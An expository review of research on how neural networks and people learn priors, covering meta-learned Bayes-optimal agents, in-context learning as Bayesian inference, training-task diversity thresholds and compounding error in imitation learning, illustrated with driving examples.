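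In the task with a cue, the network could read the context from its input, but the networks in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) had to infer the hidden facts of each task as it went on. These networks were LSTMs, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. In ten prediction tasks, each 20-step episode began with a random draw of a hidden quantity, such as a coin's rate of heads. In four other tasks, the network chose repeatedly between two slot machines with unknown payouts, so it sometimes had to give up a likely reward to learn more about the other machine.

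Mikulik and colleagues could calculate the ideal strategy for all 14 tasks. They trained ten networks on each task, and the networks' predictions and rewards almost exactly matched those of the ideal strategy. In two illustrated cases, the match continued for 30 steps, although training episodes had lasted only 20.

The researchers also tested whether the networks worked like the ideal strategy internally. To predict the next coin flip, the ideal strategy needs only the number of heads and tails so far. They trained a separate network to translate the LSTM's internal state into the ideal strategy's state, and the translated states produced nearly the right outputs. Translation in the other direction often worked less well. A likely reason is that the LSTM's state retains information that the ideal strategy discards, such as the order of the flips. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads give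 the same counts but may leave the LSTM in different states.

On the slot-machine tasks, even untrained networks had states that translated well, so the internal match there is weaker evidence of learning. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that a large random network gives nearly every history its own state, from which a translator can recover the counts. The behavioural results are therefore stronger than the structural ones, and both come from tasks simple enough to have a known solution.

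A drawback of Bayes-optimal agents, according to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), is that they act in new situations as if they knew the odds. People tend to avoid unknown odds, which may be an advantage when safety is at stake. The paper describes changes to training that make agents sensitive to such gaps in their knowledge.

### When the context changes without warning

In those tasks, the hidden quantity stayed the same for a whole episode. But a driver's context can change during a journey, so a useful prior has to cover both how often contexts change and what happens in each.

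Suppose coin A lands heads 20% of the time and coin B 80%. An ideal predictor knows that coin A was used for the last toss and that there is a 1% chance of a swap before each new toss. If the next four tosses are all heads, the probability it gives to coin B being in use rises to 4%, 17%, 46% and then 77%. If the chance of a swap is 10%, that probability reaches 68% after two heads. A system may therefore be slow to change its expectations because it has correctly learned that changes are rare.

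Neural networks can also learn this kind of inference. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) cites *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* as evidence that networks can reach ideal predictions when the source changes partway through a sequence and they have to infer where. But researchers can train small networks on as much data as they like, and it is less obvious that a learner could discover the contexts from as much experience as a person gets in an hour.

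Peck, Lu and Rissman (2026) tested this with people and networks in *Spontaneous emergence of context-dependent statistical learning in humans and neural networks*. Fifty people watched a stream of 1,600 images of unfamiliar objects for about 44 minutes. Each object had a small × or + on it, and participants only had to press a button to show which. The researchers told them that parts of the sequence might become familiar, but not that it had any structure.

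The stream consisted of pairs of objects, and in most pairs the second object depended on which of two contexts was in force. For example, object X came before object Y in context A and before object Z in context B. There were 11 objects in total and five pairs in each context. One pair was the same in both contexts, three pairs used the same six objects in different combinations, and one pair had a second object that appeared only in that context. The context switched after every 50 pairs, with no signal except the pairs themselves. A second group of 50 people saw the same kind of stream, but with a white or black border around each object to mark the context.

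Afterwards, participants saw three pairs from one context and then the first object of another pair, and chose which of two objects should come next. In the hardest questions, the wrong option would have been correct in the other context. Someone who had learned only that X goes with both Y and Z would have to guess on these questions, while someone who knew both sets of pairs could answer all of them, because any one of the three pairs that differed between contexts would reveal the context.

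The two groups combined scored above chance on the demanding questions in each context, and did better on the pair that never changed. The border made no reliable difference. The estimated gap between the groups across all context-dependent questions was 0.38 percentage points (95% interval −4.1 to 4.6). Peck and colleagues suggest that the border may have been too subtle to help, or that recent pairs gave enough information without it. Most participants showed no explicit awareness of the pairs.

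The button presses during the stream also suggest gradual learning. If people anticipate the second object in a pair, they should respond to it faster than to the first, which is unpredictable. In the group without borders, people were at first slower on the second objects of context-dependent pairs, perhaps because they still expected the pairs of the previous context. This difference shrank steadily and had nearly disappeared by the last quarter of the stream. Earlier studies with streams of sound had not found people learning both of two conflicting structures without instructions or obvious cues, so the result may depend on the kind of material or on how often the contexts alternate.

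### Which networks learned both contexts?

Peck and colleagues gave networks the same amount of experience. Each network trained on one stream of 1,600 objects, predicting the next object at every step, with no information about contexts or where pairs began. The networks were GRUs with 150 hidden units. Like LSTMs, GRUs use gates to control what their memory keeps. Other designs, including recurrent networks without gates, had learned the task less well.

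The researchers mainly varied the size of each network's random starting weights. They drew these weights from between −r and +r, using eight values of r from 0.08 (the software's default for a network of this size) to 1.4. They trained 50 networks at each value, froze the weights, and gave the networks the same test as the people.

| Range of starting weights | Context A | Context B (the last one in training) |
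|---|---|---|
| ±0.08 and ±0.2 | Below 60% correct overall, and near zero on the demanding questions | About 90% correct overall |
| ±0.6 | Above chance on the demanding questions | Above chance on the demanding questions |
| ±1.0 to ±1.4 | Near chance on the demanding questions | Near chance on the demanding questions |

Only the networks that started at ±0.6 were above chance on the demanding questions in both contexts, and they also came closest to the human scores. Networks with small starting weights retained some of context A, since they could reject objects that never followed the cue, but they gave context B's answer when the two contexts conflicted. They were also slow to adjust after a switch during training, so the three pairs before each test question were probably too few to change their predictions. A driving system with this weakness would keep predicting freeway conditions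 for some time after leaving the freeway.

In the successful networks, the same object produced clearly different patterns of activity in the two contexts, and the difference was spread over many units. Across 300 networks, those with a larger difference tended to do better on the demanding questions in both contexts. The analysis behind this correlation left out the networks with the smallest starting weights, whose lopsided results would have distorted it. Peck and colleagues found the same overall dependence on starting weights when they gave the networks visual features of the objects instead of arbitrary codes, and when they removed the pair with a context-specific object.

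The statistical evidence for success in context A was modest. The reported p-value of 0.004 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test corrected for all eight ranges would narrowly miss the usual threshold of 0.05. Treating 0.6 as a special number would be unwise, especially as the researchers did not systematically vary the learning rate or number of layers.

These results do not contradict the derivation, which describes a network after successful training. Quax and colleagues used a million training signals per network, while each of these networks made 1,599 predictions. With so little data, the network's starting weights, which are its inductive bias here, strongly influence what it learns.

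Peck and colleagues describe a similar idea from research on human movement, proposed in 2021 by Heald, Lengyel and Wolpert, who argued that people infer when the context has changed and keep separate memories for different contexts. New learning in one context then need not erase what a person learned in another. Animal studies are consistent with this, since an animal that has stopped showing a learned fear in one place may show it again elsewhere. Some earlier network models had special parts for inferring the context, or an input that identified it. The ±0.6 networks had neither, so a single set of weights can apparently keep two conflicting sets of expectations separate. It is unknown whether the brain does this in the same way.

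### In-context learning as inference

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that in-context learning works by large language models using the examples in the input to infer a hidden context, much as the coin predictor uses the tosses to infer the source.

In their model, every training document has a hidden concept, such as "short biography". To generate a document, one first draws a concept from a prior and then draws the words from a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between unseen states and emits a word from each. The concept sets the probabilities of the moves. A network that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the opening words.

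Now suppose a user types that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then begins a sentence about Marie Curie. The ideal prediction is an average over concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each example multiplies the odds between concepts by a likelihood ratio. If each example is half as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one, ten examples reduce the wrong concept's odds by a factor of about 1,000. The right concept soon dominates the average, and under that concept "Polish" is the most likely continuation. On this account, the network uses the examples to pick out something it had already learned in pretraining, though it appears to learn a task from them.

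Lists of this kind are unlike most text. A biography tends to go from name to nationality to occupation, and rarely from one person's nationality to another person's name. Each such jump is improbable under every concept and may mislead the inference. Xie and colleagues proved that the most likely output still becomes the correct one as the number of examples grows, provided that each example gives more information about the concept than the jumps can obscure. The proof assumes that the network has learned the document frequencies exactly and that pretraining included the concept behind the prompt.

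They also trained networks on artificial documents generated in this way. Both LSTMs and transformers, the design behind current language models, learned from examples in the input, and learned better when the examples were longer or there were more of them. When the researchers altered the structure of the documents, they found that the hidden concepts were crucial to this ability. But larger networks learned better from examples than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss, which the theory does not explain. The experiments make the account plausible for real language models but do not show that it is correct, because nobody knows the true concepts or frequencies behind ordinary text.

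### Do language models pass formal checks of consistency?

If the order of observations is irrelevant, a Bayesian predictor must satisfy the martingale property. Its forecast for the next observation must equal its forecast for one further ahead, and generating some of the observations in between from its own forecasts must not change the forecast on average. For example, after a coin from the second source lands heads in three of four tosses, the forecast for heads is 11/14, or 0.786. If the predictor then generates a head as the next toss, the forecast rises to 0.8, and if it generates a tail, the forecast falls to 0.733. It generates heads 78.6% of the time, so the average is still 0.786. The average should not change, because a toss the predictor generated itself contains no new information.

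In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property to test Llama 2, Mistral 7B and four OpenAI models from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They gave the models a series of observations, had them generate many continuations, and checked whether the averages stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reference model. With 50 coin tosses in the input and 25 generated tosses, most models passed most of the checks, though GPT-4 failed for two of the three coins. The models failed more often with 100 generated tosses.

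The models did worse on other data. When the observations were numbers from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the check in the main comparison. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the observations were short text records of patients' symptoms and diagnoses. Falck and colleagues illustrate the danger with a drug trial in which a company asks a language model to fill in the results of patients not yet observed. If the model fails the check, its conclusion can change just because it generated more imaginary patients.

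Another test examined the models' uncertainty about the coin. A Bayesian predictor's uncertainty should fall by about half when it sees four times as many tosses. Uncertainty fell more slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when it had seen few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral 7B came closer to the Bayesian ideal. Falck and colleagues concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

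The scope of this conclusion depends on what the models should have expected. Suppose the chance that someone swaps the two coins is 1% per toss, and the ideal predictor is certain that coin A was in use on the last toss. Its forecast is 0.21 for the next toss but 0.39 for the fiftieth toss from now, because someone may well have swapped the coins by then. This predictor fails the martingale check even though it is perfectly Bayesian for coins that may be swapped. Order also matters in ordinary text, where topics change and later sentences depend on earlier ones. A language model could therefore fail the check because its prior allows for change, which would be reasonable given its training data.

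This defence does not help someone entering the results of a drug trial, who knows that their order is irrelevant and needs predictions that do not depend on it. An expectation of change might also explain why some models' uncertainty shrank too slowly, but it does not explain why GPT-3.5 was overconfident after a few tosses.

Falck and colleagues acknowledge that a language model could at best approximate Bayesian inference. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each generated toss, the chance of at least one such error is 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. This is why they concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers. The failures on longer runs of coin tosses are therefore weaker evidence than the failures on the bell-curve data, where the continuations were half as long as the input.

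GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 did worse than the largest GPT-3 model on the coin tosses. Falck and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, may be responsible. This is plausible because the derivation applies to a network that minimises log loss on its training data, and instruction tuning changes either the data or the objective. All these models are several generations old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

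Genewein and colleagues defend the Bayesian view, though they do not cite Falck and colleagues. They accept that limited data, imperfect training and unfamiliar inputs may keep large models from ideal Bayesian prediction, but argue that models should get closer to it as they improve. Their experiments use small networks, whose predictions they can compare with exact answers. They trained an LSTM and a transformer on coins whose rates of heads were spread evenly between 0 and 1, then looked for a six-item prompt that would make the networks ideal predictors for a narrower set of coins.

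For a single coin with a 20% rate of heads, only a "soft" prompt worked, made of finely adjusted numbers instead of actual tosses. No prompt worked for a mixture of two coins with rates of 20% and 80%, even when lengthened to 25 items. The Bayesian account predicts this difference for ordinary prompts. Starting from an even spread of rates, any series of tosses leads to a posterior with a single peak near the proportion of heads in the series, so no series can lead to a posterior that allows only 20% and 80% and nothing in between.

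The two priors lead to different predictions. After six heads in ten tosses, someone who knows about the two coins should put the chance of another head at 0.76, while someone who started from the even spread should put it at 0.58. Networks with the even-spread prior could not acquire the two-coin prior through their input. Genewein and colleagues could give it to them by retraining their weights, but this permanently altered the networks.

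## How does the variety of training data decide which prior is learned?

If a network predicts its training data as well as possible, its prior is the mix of tasks in those data. But no training set includes every situation that will come up later. Someone who has driven on 200 residential streets could expect the next one to be a copy of one of them, or could work out what residential streets are generally like and how much they vary. Both approaches fit the 200 streets, but only the general knowledge helps much on a new street.

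Researchers can tell which kind of prior a network has learned by training it on a fixed list of tasks and testing it on tasks outside that list.

### Two ideal estimators

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, did this with linear regression. In each of their tasks, an output y depends on eight inputs x through eight hidden coefficients w, plus some random noise:

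y = w · x + noise

Each prompt contains up to 16 pairs of inputs and outputs that share one set of coefficients, and the network predicts each output from the pairs before it. Before training, the researchers drew M sets of coefficients from a bell curve centred on zero. Every training sequence used one of these M sets, with new inputs and new noise. In the main experiment, an eight-layer transformer was trained on 128 million sequences.

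The penalty in training was the squared error, not the log loss of the earlier derivation, but the logic is the same. For a network that trains on M equally common tasks, the ideal estimate of the coefficients is therefore a weighted average of the M sets:

ŵ = Σi p(wi | examples) × wi

p(wi | examples) is proportional to exp[ −Σj (yj − wi · xj)² / 2σ² ]

Here σ² is the noise variance, which was 0.25. A training task gets a large weight if its coefficients come close to producing the outputs in the prompt. Tasks that aren't on the list get no weight.

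If the tasks could come from anywhere on the bell curve, the ideal estimate is a different one, called ridge regression:

ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

X holds the inputs, with one row per example, y holds the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero, the centre of the bell curve, and has less effect as the number of examples grows. Without it, the estimate would be the ordinary line of best fit.

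A case with one input and two training tasks shows how the estimators differ. Suppose that the coefficient was either 1 or −1 in training, and that every example in the prompt has x = 1 and happens to contain no noise.

| Examples so far | Weighted average, true value 1 | Ridge, true value 1 | Weighted average, true value 0.4 | Ridge, true value 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
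| 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.39 |

On the familiar task, the weighted average is right after one example, while ridge regression needs more. On the new task, ridge regression approaches the true value, but the weighted average settles on 1. More examples cannot correct this error, because the weighted average gives the true value a prior probability of zero, which Bayes' rule never raises.

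### The threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, Raventós and colleagues' network performed like the weighted average. It was close to ideal on those tasks and much worse than ridge regression on new ones. With more training tasks, it began to do better than the weighted average on new tasks and slightly worse on its training tasks.

The researchers then increased the amount of training without changing the list of tasks. With shorter lists, the extra training made the network better at memorising the tasks, as one would expect. But once the list passed a length somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks (2^14 and 2^15), extra training instead brought the network's predictions closer to ridge regression, on new and familiar tasks alike. A lack of repetition doesn't explain this, since a network with 32,768 tasks was trained on each of them about 3,900 times in the main experiment.

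Another test used blends of two training tasks. On a halfway blend, a network trained on 32 tasks did as badly as the weighted average. One trained on 1,024 tasks did better than the weighted average but worse than ridge regression, and one trained on 32,768 matched ridge regression.

A network might also seem to generalise because it stores the training tasks imprecisely, so that each one also covers some similar tasks. To check this, Raventós and colleagues replaced each training task in the weighted average with a small bell curve, and chose the width that worked best on new tasks. The network still outperformed this blurred version with 8,192 or more training tasks, so imprecise storage alone does not explain the result.

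Xie and colleagues propose that a language model uses the examples in a prompt to pick out a concept it learned in pretraining. This account fits these networks well when the variety of their training data is below the threshold, but above it they can work out coefficients that did not appear in their training.

### Why a network misses its own ideal

Raventós and colleagues call the behaviour above the threshold non-Bayesian because the network departs from the weighted average, which is the Bayesian ideal for the training data. Ridge regression makes larger errors than the weighted average on the training tasks, but this departure allows the network to solve new tasks. A network that reached the lowest possible training loss would give every task outside the training set a probability of zero.

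Ridge regression is Bayesian if the coefficients are assumed to come from a bell curve. It is unclear why a network trained on a finite list of coefficients would learn that prior, since a prior restricted to the list would give a lower training loss. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the strategy a network learns depends on a tradeoff between how well the strategy fits the data and how complicated it is.

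They trained transformers on regression, a classification task and a task with urns. In the urn task, the network is given a series of balls drawn from one urn and predicts the type of the next ball. A memorising predictor averages over the urns in the training set, giving more weight to those that better fit the balls drawn so far. A generalising predictor doesn't use the training urns. It counts the balls of each type drawn so far and adds one imaginary ball per type, much as the ideal coin predictor added imaginary tosses. In all three settings, the networks' outputs mostly resembled those of one of these two predictors, and which one depended on the number of training tasks and the length of training.

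Wurgaft and colleagues describe the balance between the two predictors with a formula:

log odds of memorising = γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ΔK

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is on the training data. ΔK is how much more complex the memorising predictor is. To estimate complexity, the researchers compressed the code and data each predictor needs, measured the size of the result, and raised that size to a power β. They fitted α, β and γ to the networks' behaviour.

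Early in training N is small, so the difference in complexity dominates and the network generalises. As training continues, the memorising predictor's advantage in loss builds up until it outweighs the difference in complexity, and the network memorises. A longer list of tasks delays this in two ways. The memorising predictor becomes more complex, because it has to include the whole list, and its advantage in loss shrinks, because a longer list more closely resembles the full distribution.

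The delay can grow very quickly. Setting the log odds to zero gives the step at which the network switches:

N* = [ ΔK / (γ × ΔL) ]^(1/(1−α))

Suppose α is 0.5, and doubling the number of tasks doubles ΔK and halves ΔL. The fraction is then four times as large, so the switch comes after 16 times as many steps. These figures are only an illustration, but in the urn task the time to the switch did grow more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

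The formula closely fit the behavior of real networks. Wurgaft and colleagues repeated the analysis for 72 combinations of task, network width, prompt length and number of dimensions. For regression, the formula accounted for an average of 97% of the variance in the networks' predictions. It also predicted networks in conditions not used to fit it, which makes it stronger evidence than a Bayesian description fitted after the fact. However, the formula covers only settings with two serious candidate strategies, and the researchers acknowledge that a program's compressed size is a crude measure of how hard the program is for a transformer to carry out.

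On this view, the dispute over whether in-context learning is Bayesian is partly about which prior to assume. A generalising network is not ideal if the prior reflects only its training data, but it may be close to ideal if the prior also reflects an inductive bias towards simple strategies.

### Does the threshold last?

The two groups disagree about what would happen if training went on much longer. Raventós and colleagues trained a smaller network four times as long as before and found the same threshold. Above it, the networks kept approaching ridge regression throughout training, and their progress looked very similar to that of networks given a new task in every sequence. The researchers concluded that something about the learning itself changes at the threshold, although they note that any experiment has a finite number of steps.

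Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In their urn experiments, even networks trained on many different tasks drifted slowly towards the memorising predictor. If their formula is right, the threshold is the level of variety above which the switch takes longer than anyone has trained. They also accept that the switch might never happen, because with enough tasks the two predictors give almost the same outputs and ΔL is close to zero. The disagreement may make little difference to a developer with a fixed training budget, but it matters more to someone who plans to keep training a network on the same data, because the network could lose an ability it showed in earlier tests.

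Both groups found that networks with more capacity tend to memorise more. Raventós and colleagues' smaller network had a threshold of about 2,900 tasks, which rose when they made the network wider or deeper. Widening their main network had no effect, so capacity may stop mattering beyond a certain size. In the experiments of Wurgaft and colleagues, wider networks switched to memorising more readily, which is consistent with a weaker penalty on complexity. A larger network may therefore need more varied training data before it generalises.

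Weight decay, a common technique that keeps a network's weights small during training, has the opposite effect. As Raventós and colleagues increased it a thousandfold, the threshold of variety that a network needed fell steadily. But past this threshold, networks with more weight decay matched ridge regression less closely, which means they generalised somewhat less well.

### How much variety is enough?

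When Raventós and colleagues raised the number of dimensions from 8 to 16 and then 32, the threshold rose from about 2^14 to 2^15 and then 2^16 tasks, or about 2,000 tasks per dimension. The number of possible tasks grows much faster. If each dimension's coefficient could only be low, medium or high, there would be 6,561 combinations in 8 dimensions and nearly 2 × 10^15 in 32. This suggests that a network does not need to see something close to every possible task.

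*Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) explains this proportional growth using a simplified transformer whose errors can be calculated. The paper measures how much worse the transformer does on new tasks than on training tasks. With very long prompts and a great deal of training, this gap closes once there are as many training tasks as dimensions. This is roughly because, with fewer tasks than dimensions, the training tasks never vary in some directions, so the network cannot learn how tasks differ along them. The weighted average would need exponentially many tasks to close the gap.

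Some steps in the calculation rely on plausible arguments instead of full proofs, but simulations of the simplified network agreed with the results. The theory explains why the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to the dimension better than it predicts the number itself. It puts the change at one task per dimension, whereas the full transformers needed about 2,000 per dimension. Part of the difference is that Lu and colleagues define the change by the gap in error, while Raventós and colleagues define it by the direction in which further training moves the network. A full transformer can probably also memorise much more than the simplified one.

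This result is encouraging for systems that must handle many combinations of circumstances, such as road type, weather and time of day. But it depends on all the tasks following one simple rule. If pedestrians behaved in an unrelated way in each combination, a network would need training data from every combination.

### People and transformers on the same task

In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) tested whether variety affects people in the same way. Across several experiments, 530 people learned a task they could solve either by memory or by a rule. A ring of seven pictures and seven numbers surrounded a central picture. During training, the central picture also appeared in the ring, and the correct answer was always the number three steps clockwise from it. Nobody told the participants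 this rule, but they saw the correct answer after every trial. Each picture always had the same number, so participants could also memorise the pairs.

The researchers varied how often pictures repeated by making the frequency of the k-th most common picture proportional to 1/k^α. With α = 0, all 150 training trials had a different central picture. With α = 1, the most common picture appeared 25 times. With α = 4, only three pictures appeared, one of them 139 times.

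Participants then took tests without feedback. One tested the rule with new pictures, and another tested memory with an old picture that was missing from the ring. The researchers gave the same tests to small two-layer transformers. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Training | Rule test, people | Rule test, transformers | Memory test, people | Memory test, transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
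| No repeated pictures (α = 0) | 85.7% | Nearly 100% | 7.3% | Chance |
| Mostly one picture (α = 4) | 17.0% | About 10% | 97.4% | Nearly 100% |

Both kinds of learner switched from the rule to memory at around α = 1. The results held when the experiment was repeated with 120 new people. People's accuracy during training did not depend reliably on α, so their training scores did not show which strategy they had learned. Similarly, a company that tested a driving system only on familiar routes would have difficulty telling which strategy it had learned.

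Another test used a familiar picture, but the rule gave a different number from the one that went with the picture in training. People and transformers with varied training mostly followed the rule, while those with repetitive training mostly gave the remembered number. The remembered number acts like a very strong prior that the evidence on the screen barely shifts.

Few learners acquired both strategies from these distributions. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield therefore drew half of the training trials from the varied distribution and half from a repetitive one with α = 2. After training on this mixture, 34% of people and 62% of transformers did well on both the rule test and the memory test. Learners can therefore acquire both strategies when the data contain enough variety and enough repetition.

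The order of training affected people and transformers differently. Two groups of 50 people did the same kinds of trial, but one group had the varied trials first and the other had the repetitive trials first. The group that started with variety did better on the rule test and equally well on the memory test. People who had begun by memorising pictures had trouble finding the rule afterwards.

Transformers ended up with only one strategy, whichever kind of trial came first. In the second half of training, they learned what suited the new trials and lost what they had learned before. Similarly, the networks of Peck and colleagues that started with small weights gave answers that fit the most recent context. For such networks, mixing the two kinds of trial throughout training works better than separating them.

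A transformer that had learned the rule linked all the pictures to their numbers at once, whereas people linked only the one they needed. In the transformer, one component linked each picture to the number three places further on, and another found the copy of the central picture. To follow people's steps, the researchers blurred the screen except for a small window that participants moved with the mouse. People with varied training usually uncovered the matching picture (in 84.5% of rule trials, against 43.0% for people with repetitive training) and then the number three places further on.

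Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield warn against concluding that people and transformers use the same algorithm. People also had far less training, at most 150 trials compared with 640,000 sequences for each transformer, but they already knew from everyday life that puzzles tend to have rules. Given these differences, it is more striking that the two respond similarly to repetition.

### Rare and extreme tasks

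Besides repetition, training distributions differ in how often they include extreme cases. A distribution has heavy tails if values far from the centre are rare, but much less rare than on a bell curve. Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, found that heavy tails help with unusual tasks but require more training tasks.

Their argument starts with an ideal Bayesian predictor. After T examples, the main part of the limit on its error is proportional to

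log( 1 / π(w*) ) / T

where π(w*) is the density that the training distribution gives to the true task. The rarer the task was in training, the more examples the predictor needs to recognise it. For a task six standard deviations from the centre, the logarithm is 18.9 under a bell curve and 7.7 under a common heavy-tailed distribution with the same spread (Student's t with three degrees of freedom). The predictor with the bell-curve prior therefore needs about two and a half times as many examples to get the same guarantee. At 1.5 standard deviations the order reverses, with 2.0 for the bell curve and 2.8 for the heavy-tailed distribution.

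Transformers showed the same pattern. Azizian and Hasan trained them on regression tasks drawn from four distributions with the same spread but different tail weights, then tested them on tasks from distributions whose centre had shifted. When every training sequence contained a new task, the networks trained on light-tailed distributions did best after small shifts, and those trained on heavy-tailed distributions did best after large ones.

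But when the training list was short, the networks trained on tasks from a heavy-tailed distribution lost their advantage. A short list from such a distribution contains few extreme tasks, and those few can differ greatly from one list to the next. The researchers also proved a limit on how much worse a network does on new tasks than in training, and the limit is looser when the tails are heavier. Adding unusual cases to a training set may therefore help only if there are many of them.

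Variety also matters more when the items within a sequence depend strongly on each other. In an experiment with artificial time series, Azizian and Hasan cut the number of training tasks from 5,000 to 500. The error tripled for series in which the distant past had a strong influence, but barely changed when that influence was weak. In driving footage, each frame closely resembles the last, so an hour of video from one street may contain little variety despite its many frames.

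### From regression to large models

These experiments are good evidence that a transformer can learn a broader prior than the one that best fits its training data. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold when they replaced the bell curve with a more sharply peaked distribution, and Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks move between memorising and generalising in three settings. The direction of each effect also seems fairly dependable. More variety favours general strategies, while more capacity and longer training tend to favour memorising.

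Azizian and Hasan point out that the number of tasks a network needs varies greatly between settings, so we can't use 2^14 to estimate how many kinds of text a language model needs, or how many streets a driving system needs. A more basic problem, which Raventós and colleagues raise, is that nobody knows how to divide ordinary text into tasks and count them. Without that count, we can't calculate the two ideal estimators, and it is hard to tell whether a language model has generalised or has met something similar before.

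The "new" tasks in the threshold experiments still came from the same bell curve as the training tasks. A network that matches ridge regression on them has learned how tasks vary within that distribution, but it may still do badly on tasks from far outside it, as the tests with a moved centre showed.

The practical claim most worth testing on large systems is that more data without more variety can make a system worse at new tasks. With fewer training tasks than the threshold, the networks of Raventós and colleagues got worse at new tasks when they trained for longer on the same ones. If driving systems behave similarly, another million kilometres on the same routes could improve a system's performance there and weaken it elsewhere. The regression experiments make this a reasonable hypothesis, but testing it would require comparing two copies of a driving system trained on equal amounts of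 footage, one from few routes and the other from many.

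## Does it matter whether a system learns by imitation, by reward or by self-play?

The training data limit which situations a system can learn about, and the training signal affects what it learns about each one. Suppose a careful driver slows to 20 km/h outside a school, and no child steps out. A network trained to imitate a recording of this drive learns that drivers slow down there. The recording does not show what would have happened at 50 km/h, so the network may copy the slowing without learning to expect children. It will also tend to copy the driver's mistakes. People miss more hazards when hazards are rare and they receive full feedback, and a network that imitates them will probably miss the same ones.

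In reinforcement learning, the system can try 50 km/h for itself in a simulator, and it receives a large penalty when it hits a child. But its behaviour depends on both how likely an accident is and how heavily the developers penalise one, much as a human driver's braking depends on both how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. The developers also decide how often the simulated children step out, which may be far from how often real ones do.

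In self-play, copies of the system also control the other road users. Its main advantage is that it produces many dangerous situations. *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play* notes that most recorded driving is uninteresting, and that deliberately collecting rare dangerous situations is expensive and unsafe. In a simulator, the copies can crash repeatedly without endangering anyone.

### How small mistakes add up

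Imitation has a further problem, called compounding error. The recordings contain only situations that experts get into. A small steering error takes the car slightly nearer the kerb than an expert would drive. The network has seen few examples from that position, so it is more likely to make another error, which takes the car into a situation even less like those in the recordings.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how fast the cost can grow. Let ε be the chance that the imitator chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert visits. If the task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1, the imitator's total cost can exceed the expert's by as much as

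ε × T²

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the square informally. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If the imitator is completely lost from then on, it pays the full cost for each of the T − t + 1 steps that remain, so the average cost is

Σt ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) × (T − t + 1)

For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the chance of making at least one mistake is 9.5% and the sum is 4.9, about half the upper limit of 10.

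Ross and colleagues also give a limit for a policy whose error rate is ε in the situations that it reaches itself:

u × ε × T

Here u is the most that one wrong action could add to the total cost if the expert took over immediately. The last column of this table uses u = 1, and ε is 0.001 throughout.

| Steps | Upper limit, imitator trained only on the expert's situations | Average cost if the first mistake is never put right | Upper limit, policy with the same error rate in its own situations |
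|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 200 | 40 | 18.8 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 368 | 1 |

At ten decisions a second, 100 steps are ten seconds of driving and 1,000 steps are less than two minutes.

The contrast is large partly because of the assumptions. The middle columns allow for an imitator that never recovers from a mistake, though a real one often would. The last column assumes that the policy errs no more often in its own situations than an imitator does in the expert's, although its own may be harder. It also assumes that the expert could correct any mistake almost at once. If a mistake can take five steps to correct, the limit for 100 steps rises to 0.5. If a mistake can't be corrected, such as driving the car into a river, u may be as large as T, and the limit is 10 again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that, without further assumptions, no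 algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even one that can consult the expert as it learns. *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) summarises a later proof that consulting the expert does avoid it when the expert can recover from mistakes with limited loss.

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, to train a policy on the situations its own actions lead to. The policy first learns from recordings of the expert. It then takes control, and the expert marks the correct action for every situation the policy reaches. The policy trains again on all the data collected so far, and the cycle repeats. DAgger outperformed earlier methods on a racing game and on Super Mario Bros., and *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) still describes it as a standard remedy.

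DAgger adds training data from the contexts that the system's own mistakes create, which rarely appear in recordings of good drivers. Getting an expert to label these contexts is difficult. For example, a developer can't safely let a half-trained car drift towards oncoming traffic so that a human can demonstrate the right response.

### Copying the last action

An imitator can also do well on recordings for the wrong reason. Suppose a driver makes 600 decisions in a minute and brakes once, for three seconds. A rule that always repeats the previous action is wrong only twice, when the braking starts and when it stops. It is right 99.7% of the time, but a car that starts out moving and follows it will never brake.

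de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, described this problem with the example of a light on the dashboard that comes on when the driver brakes. If the network's camera can see the light, the network may learn to brake only when the light is on. This works perfectly on recordings, where the driver has already braked for some other reason. On the road nobody else presses the pedal, so the light stays off and the car doesn't brake. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to learn from the pedestrian in front of the car instead.

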